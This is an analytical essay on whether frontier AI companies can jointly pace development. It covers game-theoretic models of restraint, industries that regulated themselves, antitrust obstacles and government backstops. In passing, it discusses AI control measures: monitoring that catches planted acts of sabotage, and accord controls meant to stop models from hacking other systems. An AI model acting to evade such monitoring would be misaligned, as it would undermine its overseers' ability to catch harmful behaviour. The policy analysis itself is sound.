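Suppose A, B and C from the three-company example choose every three months whether to hold back or race. B and C hold back until one of the three races, and then race forever. As before, *d* is the weight A gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's.

- If A always holds back, it gets 6 + 6*d* + 6*d*² + … = 6/(1 − *d*).
- If A races now, it gets 9 in this round and 3 in every later one, or 9 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*).

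Holding back pays if *d* is at least 0.5. More generally, if racing yields *T* in the first round, holding back pays if

*d* ≥ (*T* − 6)/(*T* − 3).

If racing yields 30 instead of 9, because the winner gains a lasting lead, *d* must be at least 24/27, or 0.89.

A company that discounts money at 10% a year has a *d* of about 0.976 per three months. At that value, holding back is the better choice even if racing yielded 130. A company about to sell shares may be less patient, but ordinary impatience is not the main obstacle.

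Racing in every round is also stable for any value of *d*, so repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any moment. As long as the threat of a permanent race is credible, lasting joint pacing is stable exactly when neither firm would ever earn more from a race. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain.

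### The last round

If the companies know that round 12 is the last, nobody can respond to cheating in it, so all three race. Because they will race in round 12 whatever happens in round 11, cheating in round 11 has no later consequences either. The same reasoning applies to round 10, and so on back to the first round.

People in laboratories rarely follow this reasoning all the way back. In the Heidelberg experiment, for example, more than half of the players were still making ordinary contributions in the last ten rounds. But a pledge is in trouble if its signatories merely suspect that the end is near. Let *s* be A's estimate of the chance that another round will follow. At a 10% discount rate, *d* becomes 0.976*s*:

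| Payoff from racing | Lowest *s* at which A holds back | How long A must expect the game to last, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 51% | About six months |
| 30 | 91% | About two years and ten months |

A company that expects self-improving AI to settle the race within two years would therefore cheat in the second case, even if the checks were perfect.

The last round could also be the most important one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, but the second half of the progress takes only about three months because AI speeds up its own development. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in those three months.

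The temptation to cheat can also grow during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies agreements between countries. Computing power keeps growing while development is stopped, so a secret programme needs less and less time to reach the level where development stopped, and the other side has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can be sustained only through month 18.9.

The same thing can happen in the three-company example. If *d* is 0.8, A holds back as long as racing would gain it no more than 12 in the first round. If that gain starts at 3 and doubles every year, it passes 12 after two years. All three companies can foresee this, so that date works like a known last round.

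Unless the companies expect another restraint to follow a 90-day one, each could break its pledge near the end without losing the others' future cooperation. A large enough bond, returned only after the 90 days, would help prevent this.

### Detection, retaliation and outsiders

The pledges could hold even if rivals took some time to discover a breach. With the numbers used earlier to illustrate Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing survives if rivals discover a secret race before the racer's lead would raise its profit by about 84%. Embedded evaluators could probably spot a large training run in time, but better algorithms are harder to detect.

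Faster detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each decide when to stop for good, without being sure that the other is rational. If trust is very low, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. At moderate trust, faster detection can at first tempt a firm to wait until its rival has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A conditional pledge avoids some of this waiting because it binds every signatory at the same moment.

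The threat to retaliate is credible in one sense, since racing is each company's best reply to a rival that races. But once A has cheated, all three companies would do better if the other two forgave A, because each would get 6 again instead of 3 from racing forever. If A expects to be forgiven, the threat does not deter it from cheating.

A more credible punishment would make A hold back alone for one round while B and C race. All three would then hold back again. During the punishment round, A gets 0 and the others get 5 each, so each of them loses 1 by punishing A, instead of 3. If A refuses, the punishment starts over. When the checks catch every breach, this deters A if *d* is at least 0.5, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation.

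If *d* is 0.8 and the checks catch 36% of breaches, two such rounds are enough, compared with about 18 months of all-out racing under the suspension rule described earlier. But A could race secretly during its punishment. To deter that, the checks would have to catch about 78% of breaches, which might be feasible if evaluators concentrated on one company.

Competitors outside the pledge limit how many rounds the companies have. On the estimates given earlier, the American lead over China lasts only one or two full three-month rounds, or four if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying. A short pledge among the American leaders could plausibly hold without a government, but one meant to last until AI can do most AI research probably could not, because its signatories would expect an outsider to catch up and would expect a last round.

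### What race models say about information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

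Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ per unit cut, and winning instead of losing is worth *s·e*. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

*s* = μ/(*e·n*),

or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. For three teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

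| What each team knows | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 67% |
| Only its own | 50% | 81% |
| Everyone's | 53% | 75% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when enmity and μ are both low, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own. More teams usually mean more danger. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster among ignorant teams rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

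This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. But the teams in the older model choose only once, so they can't use information to respond to a breach. Before a pledge is in force, a leader can use progress figures mostly to see how close its rivals are. Once it is in force, the figures also help signatories catch cheats. This is another reason for evaluators to report only whether a company has complied. The progress curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 may have done some harm, since no pledge was in force then.

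The same difference explains much of the pessimism in recent work. In Gan's main example, which takes several of its inputs from the AI Futures Project, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance to 6%. But a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided jointly. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. However, each lab in this model chooses a single share of computing power for research and keeps it for the whole period, so no lab can respond if another cheats.

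Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab would gain as much by speeding up as it would without the accord.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is true of bare promises, but bonds and credible retaliation change the payoffs. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) makes the narrower objection that, although breaches are easier to see when there are few labs, the labs still have to pay to negotiate and verify every deal.

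If the danger is high enough, companies will hold back without enforcement. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in the summer of 2026 that the companies were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because if one lab stopped, others could stop more easily. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Irving in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, did not yet agree but was less confident than he had been two weeks earlier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. In its model, firms above a critical market size race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

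### Two industries that policed themselves

American chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and after the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Members of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members said the approach was gentle, with no force behind it.

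King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using data from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level predicted by its size and sector. Firms that joined were dirtier than average for their sectors. Members then improved no faster than other firms, and in some tests they improved more slowly.

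The evidence that members did worse is weak, since the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few firms that joined late or left early. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the programme may have helped by drawing attention to non-members. But its record doesn't support the idea that peer pressure alone changes members' behaviour. Membership may even have made poor performers look respectable, as could an AI pledge that lets companies assess themselves.

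The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Another accident could have closed every plant in the country, so, as one chief executive put it, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." INPO grades each plant, and the grades affect what operators pay their collective insurer. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

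In *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, Taylor and Wolak (2012) report that American nuclear plants produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, with no major accident after Three Mile Island. They credit INPO with much of the improvement. But output measures reliability better than safety, it was already rising before INPO existed, and there is no comparison group like King and Lenox's. The Project on Government Oversight argued in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the industry could not regulate itself and that the government's regulator had grown too close to it.

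INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox recount that INPO twice passed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. According to Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, federal law in effect made the plants one another's insurers, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | AI pledge without a government |
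|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | INPO's inspectors | Embedded evaluators |
| What a poor performer faces | Offers of help | Peer pressure, higher insurance costs, a report to the regulator | A lost bond and retaliation |
| What it gains by cutting corners | Lower costs | Little, because the government regulates its revenue | Possibly the whole market |
| What its failure does to the others | Damages their reputation | Could close their plants | May bring tougher laws, but may also send them its customers |

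AI companies do not yet suffer from one another's failures as much as nuclear operators did. For example, Anthropic's record stock market debut came only four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The pledge would have better checks than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, but signatories would be far more tempted to break their commitments than nuclear operators were.

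### Private pressure in place of a state

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that the only constraints on the AI races are financial and physical. Insurers, investors, customers and chip suppliers control some of both kinds, so they might partly replace a government in enforcing the pledges.

Insurers have a strong influence on safety in nuclear power because operators share liability for accidents. AI companies could copy this by contract, with each signatory paying part of any damages another owes. They would then have a reason to inspect one another's safeguards. But insurers are a weak check on the pace of AI development, because a secret training run that harms nobody leads to no claim, and nobody could collect on a policy after human extinction.

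Investors have a better reason to want restraint. A fund with equal stakes in A, B and C cares about their combined payoff, which is 18 if all three hold back and 13 if one races. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, so many investors hold broad stakes. But someone who owns only A's shares would prefer the 9 that A gets by racing. Investors of either kind could press a company to sign, but they are unlikely to catch a breach themselves and may not learn of one until evaluators find it.

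Large customers can demand evidence that a model is safe, but most of them want AI development to move quickly because each gains from having the best model as soon as possible. By late 2026, talk of slowing development had already unsettled some of the companies' start-up customers.

Chip suppliers and cloud providers have the most leverage. Signatories could write into their purchase contracts that deliveries stop if the panel finds a breach. As long as chips are scarce, the supplier can sell the withheld chips to another buyer, so enforcing the clause costs it little. If computing power at the frontier doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company cut off for six months ends up with half as much as its rivals.

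A company cut off from new chips would still have its old ones and could finish a training run already under way. A cloud provider can act faster by switching off rented chips. But since Google has its own chips and rents computing power to Anthropic, a pledge that relied on suppliers would bind Anthropic much more tightly than Google.

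## Whether competition law allows such an agreement

Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law even if they mean well. An illegal pledge and its bond would also be hard to enforce, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that companies acted together and that their agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

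Companies can make an agreement without signing anything. In a 1939 case, a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed them all as recipients, and asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. The Supreme Court found an agreement even though nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the proposal with one another, because each knew that the others had received it and that it would work only if they went along. A set of mutual conditional pledges would be much stronger evidence of an agreement, since each pledge names the rivals it depends on.

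Using a go-between does not solve the problem. In a brief on hotel pricing, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, argued that competitors may not hand key pricing decisions to a common body even if they never communicate directly (FTC and DOJ 2024). If courts took the same view of decisions about development, companies that sent sealed pledges to a custodian would still have made an agreement.

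Independently copying a rival is legal. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour to bring a case.

Once a plaintiff has shown that an agreement exists, courts usually apply one of two tests. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, usually in three steps. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then respond that the agreement also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

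### Why a joint delay resembles a cut in output

If three AI companies agree to delay their next models by three months, their customers have to wait and cannot avoid the delay by switching among the three. An agreement among three oil companies to pump less is much the same, and a court would condemn it without considering their reasons. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has the same form and that courts could treat it the same way.

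The companies could reply that they are limiting development, not sales, since each can still sell its existing models to anyone. But in 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to slow the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial, so no court decided which test applied.

Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses the versions of coordinated pausing described earlier:

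| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Low | Each company decides alone, so there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Substantial, but easier to defend | Each company signs only with the auditor, but A's failed test can stop B's work |
| Formal pact | High | Competitors promise one another to limit development |

A formal pact risks *per se* condemnation, though an independent auditor with objective tests would give the companies a plausible argument for the rule of reason. Felstead finds that the features that make a pledge effective also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. A's condition shows that A wanted B to sign, the custodian's announcement establishes when they made the deal, and the bond shows that the companies meant to be bound. A vaguer pledge would be harder to attack in court, but rivals could not rely on it.

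A promise made alone can also turn into an agreement later. Felstead thinks OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival might, by itself, have counted as OpenAI's own decision. But OpenAI also promised to assist the rival, and the rival would presumably have to consent to that help.

Even an offer that nobody accepts carries some risk, because the FTC can act against invitations to collude under a separate law. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons whose chief executive had offered, on a call with analysts, to end a price war with its only rival. A public offer to slow down if named rivals do the same is similar in form, though Valassis was trying to raise prices.

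### Whether safety is a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the association could not defend its ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

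AI companies would have to explain why their case is different. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. The second reason only weakly distinguishes AI, since people who drive over a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either. The companies would therefore be relying mainly on the scale of the danger.

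The companies might do better to argue that their agreement would protect competition. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because sports teams cannot produce a league without agreeing on some rules. AI companies could similarly argue that one disaster might close the whole market, and that a short pause would keep it open. But they have sold models for years without such an agreement, so they would need strong evidence of a specific danger. The rule of reason would also only give them a chance to make their case, and the NCAA lost under it.

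Some antitrust experts don't want courts to make an exception. One respondent to a November poll, published in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), thought that agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. If they did so for AI, other industries could ask them to weigh whatever social goal was popular at the time.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

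Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after the companies' leaders endorsed a slower pace. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes the subscriptions worth less. They are asking for an injunction and triple damages, which successful antitrust plaintiffs normally receive.

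The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they allege the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei proposed it in his essay and the other leaders accepted it in their replies. They trace the coordination to July, when employees of several companies signed the statement on pacing.

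The plaintiffs also cite the companies' statements about antitrust law and their joint work as evidence. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

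The complaint doesn't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

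None of the four companies had commented by the day after the filing. By early December, no ruling or formal answer from them appears to have become public.

The plaintiffs may struggle to show what the companies agreed to do, because none of the replies to Amodei contained a rate, a date or a limit. They may also struggle because working together on safety standards is different from agreeing to delay a model. A signed mutual conditional pledge would remove both difficulties for later plaintiffs, since it would state the restraint and name every company bound by it.

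The damages could be large. Suppose a court found that a three-month delay had made Anthropic's products worth 10% less to its customers. They paid $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so their loss would be about $1.7 billion, or $5 billion once tripled. A company can also be liable for losses suffered by its co-defendants' customers. For a short pledge, though, an injunction might matter more, because it could end the restraint before the court decided anything else.

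### Ways to reduce the legal risk

| Route | What it could do | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Explain how the DOJ and FTC would judge a pledge | Customers and states could still sue |
| Business review letter | Tell companies whether the DOJ intends to challenge their specific pledge | The DOJ could change its mind, and others could still sue |
| Narrow waiver | Let companies discuss safety | The waiver might not cover an agreed delay |
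| Statute | Protect a pledge from every kind of antitrust suit | Congress would have to pass it |
| Parallel unilateral promises | Avoid an agreement altogether | No company could count on its rivals |

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. From 2000 until December 2024, the DOJ and FTC had guidelines for collaboration among competitors. These included "safety zones", such as one for groups with no more than 20% of a market. The leading AI companies' combined share would almost certainly have exceeded that limit. The safety zones protected groups too small to affect competition, but a pledge on the pace of AI development works only if it includes every rival that could soon catch up.

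In 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into whether to issue new guidelines. By late June, when Felstead described the inquiry, several submissions had asked for protection for joint safety work on AI. The experts polled in November were still asking for guidance. Felstead wants the agencies to specify when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. That would help companies predict what the agencies will do, but a later administration could withdraw the new guidelines, as the previous administration did with the old ones.

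Companies can request a business review letter by describing their plan to the DOJ before acting on it. The DOJ can say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say either. If it declines, the companies could be worse off than if they had not asked, because they would have drawn attention to the plan without learning whether the DOJ would sue. They would also have to show the DOJ the proposed terms, so they should probably ask before anyone signs.

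Amodei's phrase was "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An agency can promise not to sue, but it can't stop customers from suing unless Congress has given it that power. An existing law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, might help. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements that support national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

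A president who wanted a slowdown could try to use that section for a pledge, but the Trump administration does not appear to want a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together, which is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations. The administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted protection from competitors.

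Congress has already reduced the antitrust risks of joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and it lets companies that notify the agencies limit their damages to actual losses. But the law excludes agreements that restrict how the participants supply their products, so *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* concludes that it may not cover a pause. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that have a narrow safety trigger, a time limit and a way to review them. The sample pledge described earlier would meet most of these conditions because it has a stated trigger and a 90-day limit.

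A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill to protect companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce risks from frontier AI. Company A could then warn company B about a failed test, but a promise to delay training is neither information nor assistance, so the bill probably would not cover it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports another attempt to legislate. If a law required the companies to pause, they would not need an exemption, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

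Without help from the government, each company could announce its own delay and hope that the others follow. Anthropic did this when it delayed pretraining in November, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they accept decisions of this kind. But if executives have privately discussed who will go next, a court could infer an agreement. To be legally safe, each company would need a reason to delay even if its rivals did not, and no company in the three-company example has such a reason.

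The companies could also agree on a safety standard instead of a delay. Rather than banning training, the sample pledge could bar companies from using a new model until their monitoring caught 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. A company that passed quickly could carry on, so the companies would still compete, partly on safety. Courts usually judge industry standards under the rule of reason. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. A standard is probably the agreement with the least legal risk under current American law, but it would slow development only while companies failed the test.

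### European law

A pledge that affected customers in the European Union would also have to comply with EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". Companies that violate it can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

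The carmakers' agreement made their products dirtier, whereas an AI pledge is supposed to make products safer. The EU can exempt an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pledge that included all the leading developers would be hard to reconcile with the last condition. The EU also has a general exemption for joint research, partly because joint research can bring products to market faster, but a pledge to delay would bring them to market later.

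### Safety as a cover for collusion

Companies could also use an antitrust exemption to make more money. In the three-company example, joint restraint raises the companies' combined payoff from 9 to 18, but that figure leaves out the effect on their customers, and an ordinary cartel could produce the same numbers. If the leading AI companies all slowed down, they could spend less on training and keep charging for their existing models without worrying that a rival would soon offer something better.

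Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, though they also suggest how to structure safety talks. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity when they asked for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company that fears a race might accept either remedy. But a company that wanted to keep out smaller competitors might also like both.

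Companies in other industries have used safety arguments this way. In 1980 an American fire safety association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied to what they had done. The fumes may have been a real danger, but the steel makers had a financial reason to exaggerate it.

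An exemption for AI companies could therefore cover only the restraint and exclude discussion of prices, customers or sales of existing models. It could also end on a fixed date and leave outsiders free to compete. Some features proposed earlier would also help. If evaluators report only whether a company has complied, rivals get less information they could use to collude. If forfeited bonds go to safety research, nobody profits from a breach.

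The sealed signing procedure would need to change, however. The custodian was supposed to destroy all the replies after a failed round, but this would look like destroying evidence to an antitrust investigator. The companies in the *Buist* case also have a duty to preserve relevant documents. The custodian should keep the replies sealed and release them only if a court or an antitrust agency demands them.

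These limits cannot stop companies from profiting from the pause itself. If it proved lucrative, they might want to extend it after the danger had passed. An exemption should therefore let an independent evaluator, not the companies, decide when the pause starts and when it has to end.

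## Government enforcement as a backstop

An antitrust exemption would let companies make a pledge but would not make them keep it. For that, they could rely on a backstop, meaning an outside power (usually a government) that enforces the pledge when the signatories do not. A government can support a pledge in five ways, and could use any of them alone.

| Role | What it adds to a private pledge | Position in the United States, December 2026 |
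|---|---|---|
| Permitting the pledge | Signatories no longer risk an antitrust suit | No exemption |
| Punishing false promises | A company that lies to the public pays for it, even if no rival sues | Federal and Californian law cover some lies |
| Inspecting | Officials can demand records that a company would rather hide | Mostly voluntary access |
| Penalising breaches | Fines can exceed the rivals' losses, and a court can order a company to stop training | No limit on pace to enforce |
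| Extending the terms | Companies that refused to sign have to hold back too | No such law |

Private contracts are weakest in their penalties. An American court might refuse to enforce a bond large enough to deter cheating, but the law on contractual penalties does not limit the fines a legislature can set. A government can also order a company to shut down a training run, which matters most when the company expects to gain so much from cheating that no bond would deter it.

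Inspection powers would help uncover the projects that embedded evaluators are least likely to find. An evaluator sees what the company agrees to show, but an official with a subpoena can demand the rest, and lying to a federal investigator is a crime. If the fear of prosecution raised the detection rate from 25% to 75%, the penalty needed in the three-company example would fall from 12 to 4.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

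On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and paraphrases most of the text. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control and audit at each company:

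1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

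The accord is not a mutual conditional pledge, because each company's duties are the same whether or not the others keep theirs. It also puts no limit on pace. The outside auditors could check such a limit if a later pledge set one, but the accord does not specify what records they must see or what they may publish.

Trump called the AI safety accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said AI firms should police themselves. If Meta never hired an auditor, it would break its promise to the president and the public, but nobody could sue it under the accord. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already followed several of the practices. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according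 to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for those controls in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. These commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

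The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The companies could still race even if Congress enacted the accord word for word.

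### Amodei's speed limit and the replies

Amodei's November essay goes much further. It proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties test models and can block both releases and internal training.
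- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders get access similar to an employee's.
- **A speed limit.** A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** A company can't train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security have kept up.

The fifth principle would turn a pledge's trigger and restraint into law, and the second principle would give someone the power to enforce them. American companies would then have little need to pledge to one another.

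The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests, the waits for six generations of models would total 360 to 540 days, compared with 84 days under Anthropic's 14-day rule. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

AI Futures Project proposed a stricter rule of the same kind in the summer, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a new model before the company's own AI researchers could use it. The rule would also have little effect if AI turned out to be poor at speeding up research, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to oppose it. But it would be harder to enforce than a ban on training, because auditors would have to decide whether a model's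 work counted as AI research. An exception for safety work would make this harder still, because most research helps with both safety and capabilities.

Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it has caused. But Mowshowitz doubts the plan's premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. On this view, Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the only safe option is to stop.

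Other critics point to a bill that Anthropic privately proposed to Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft, which became public in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make dangerous models harder to block than they already were.

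A secret training run that broke a pledge would rarely pose an imminent risk of that size, so the October draft would have been nearly useless as a backstop. The November essay proposes much stronger powers, but Amodei calls it an early outline. Its importance will depend on whether Anthropic lobbies for a bill that contains those powers.

### OpenAI's position and the bills in Congress

OpenAI also wants limits, but its leaders have said less about the law that would impose them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December, Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". The two companies' proposals could fit into one law. Pachocki's common limits would determine which models a company may train, and Anthropic's waiting period would determine when the company may use them for research.

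Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by then. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
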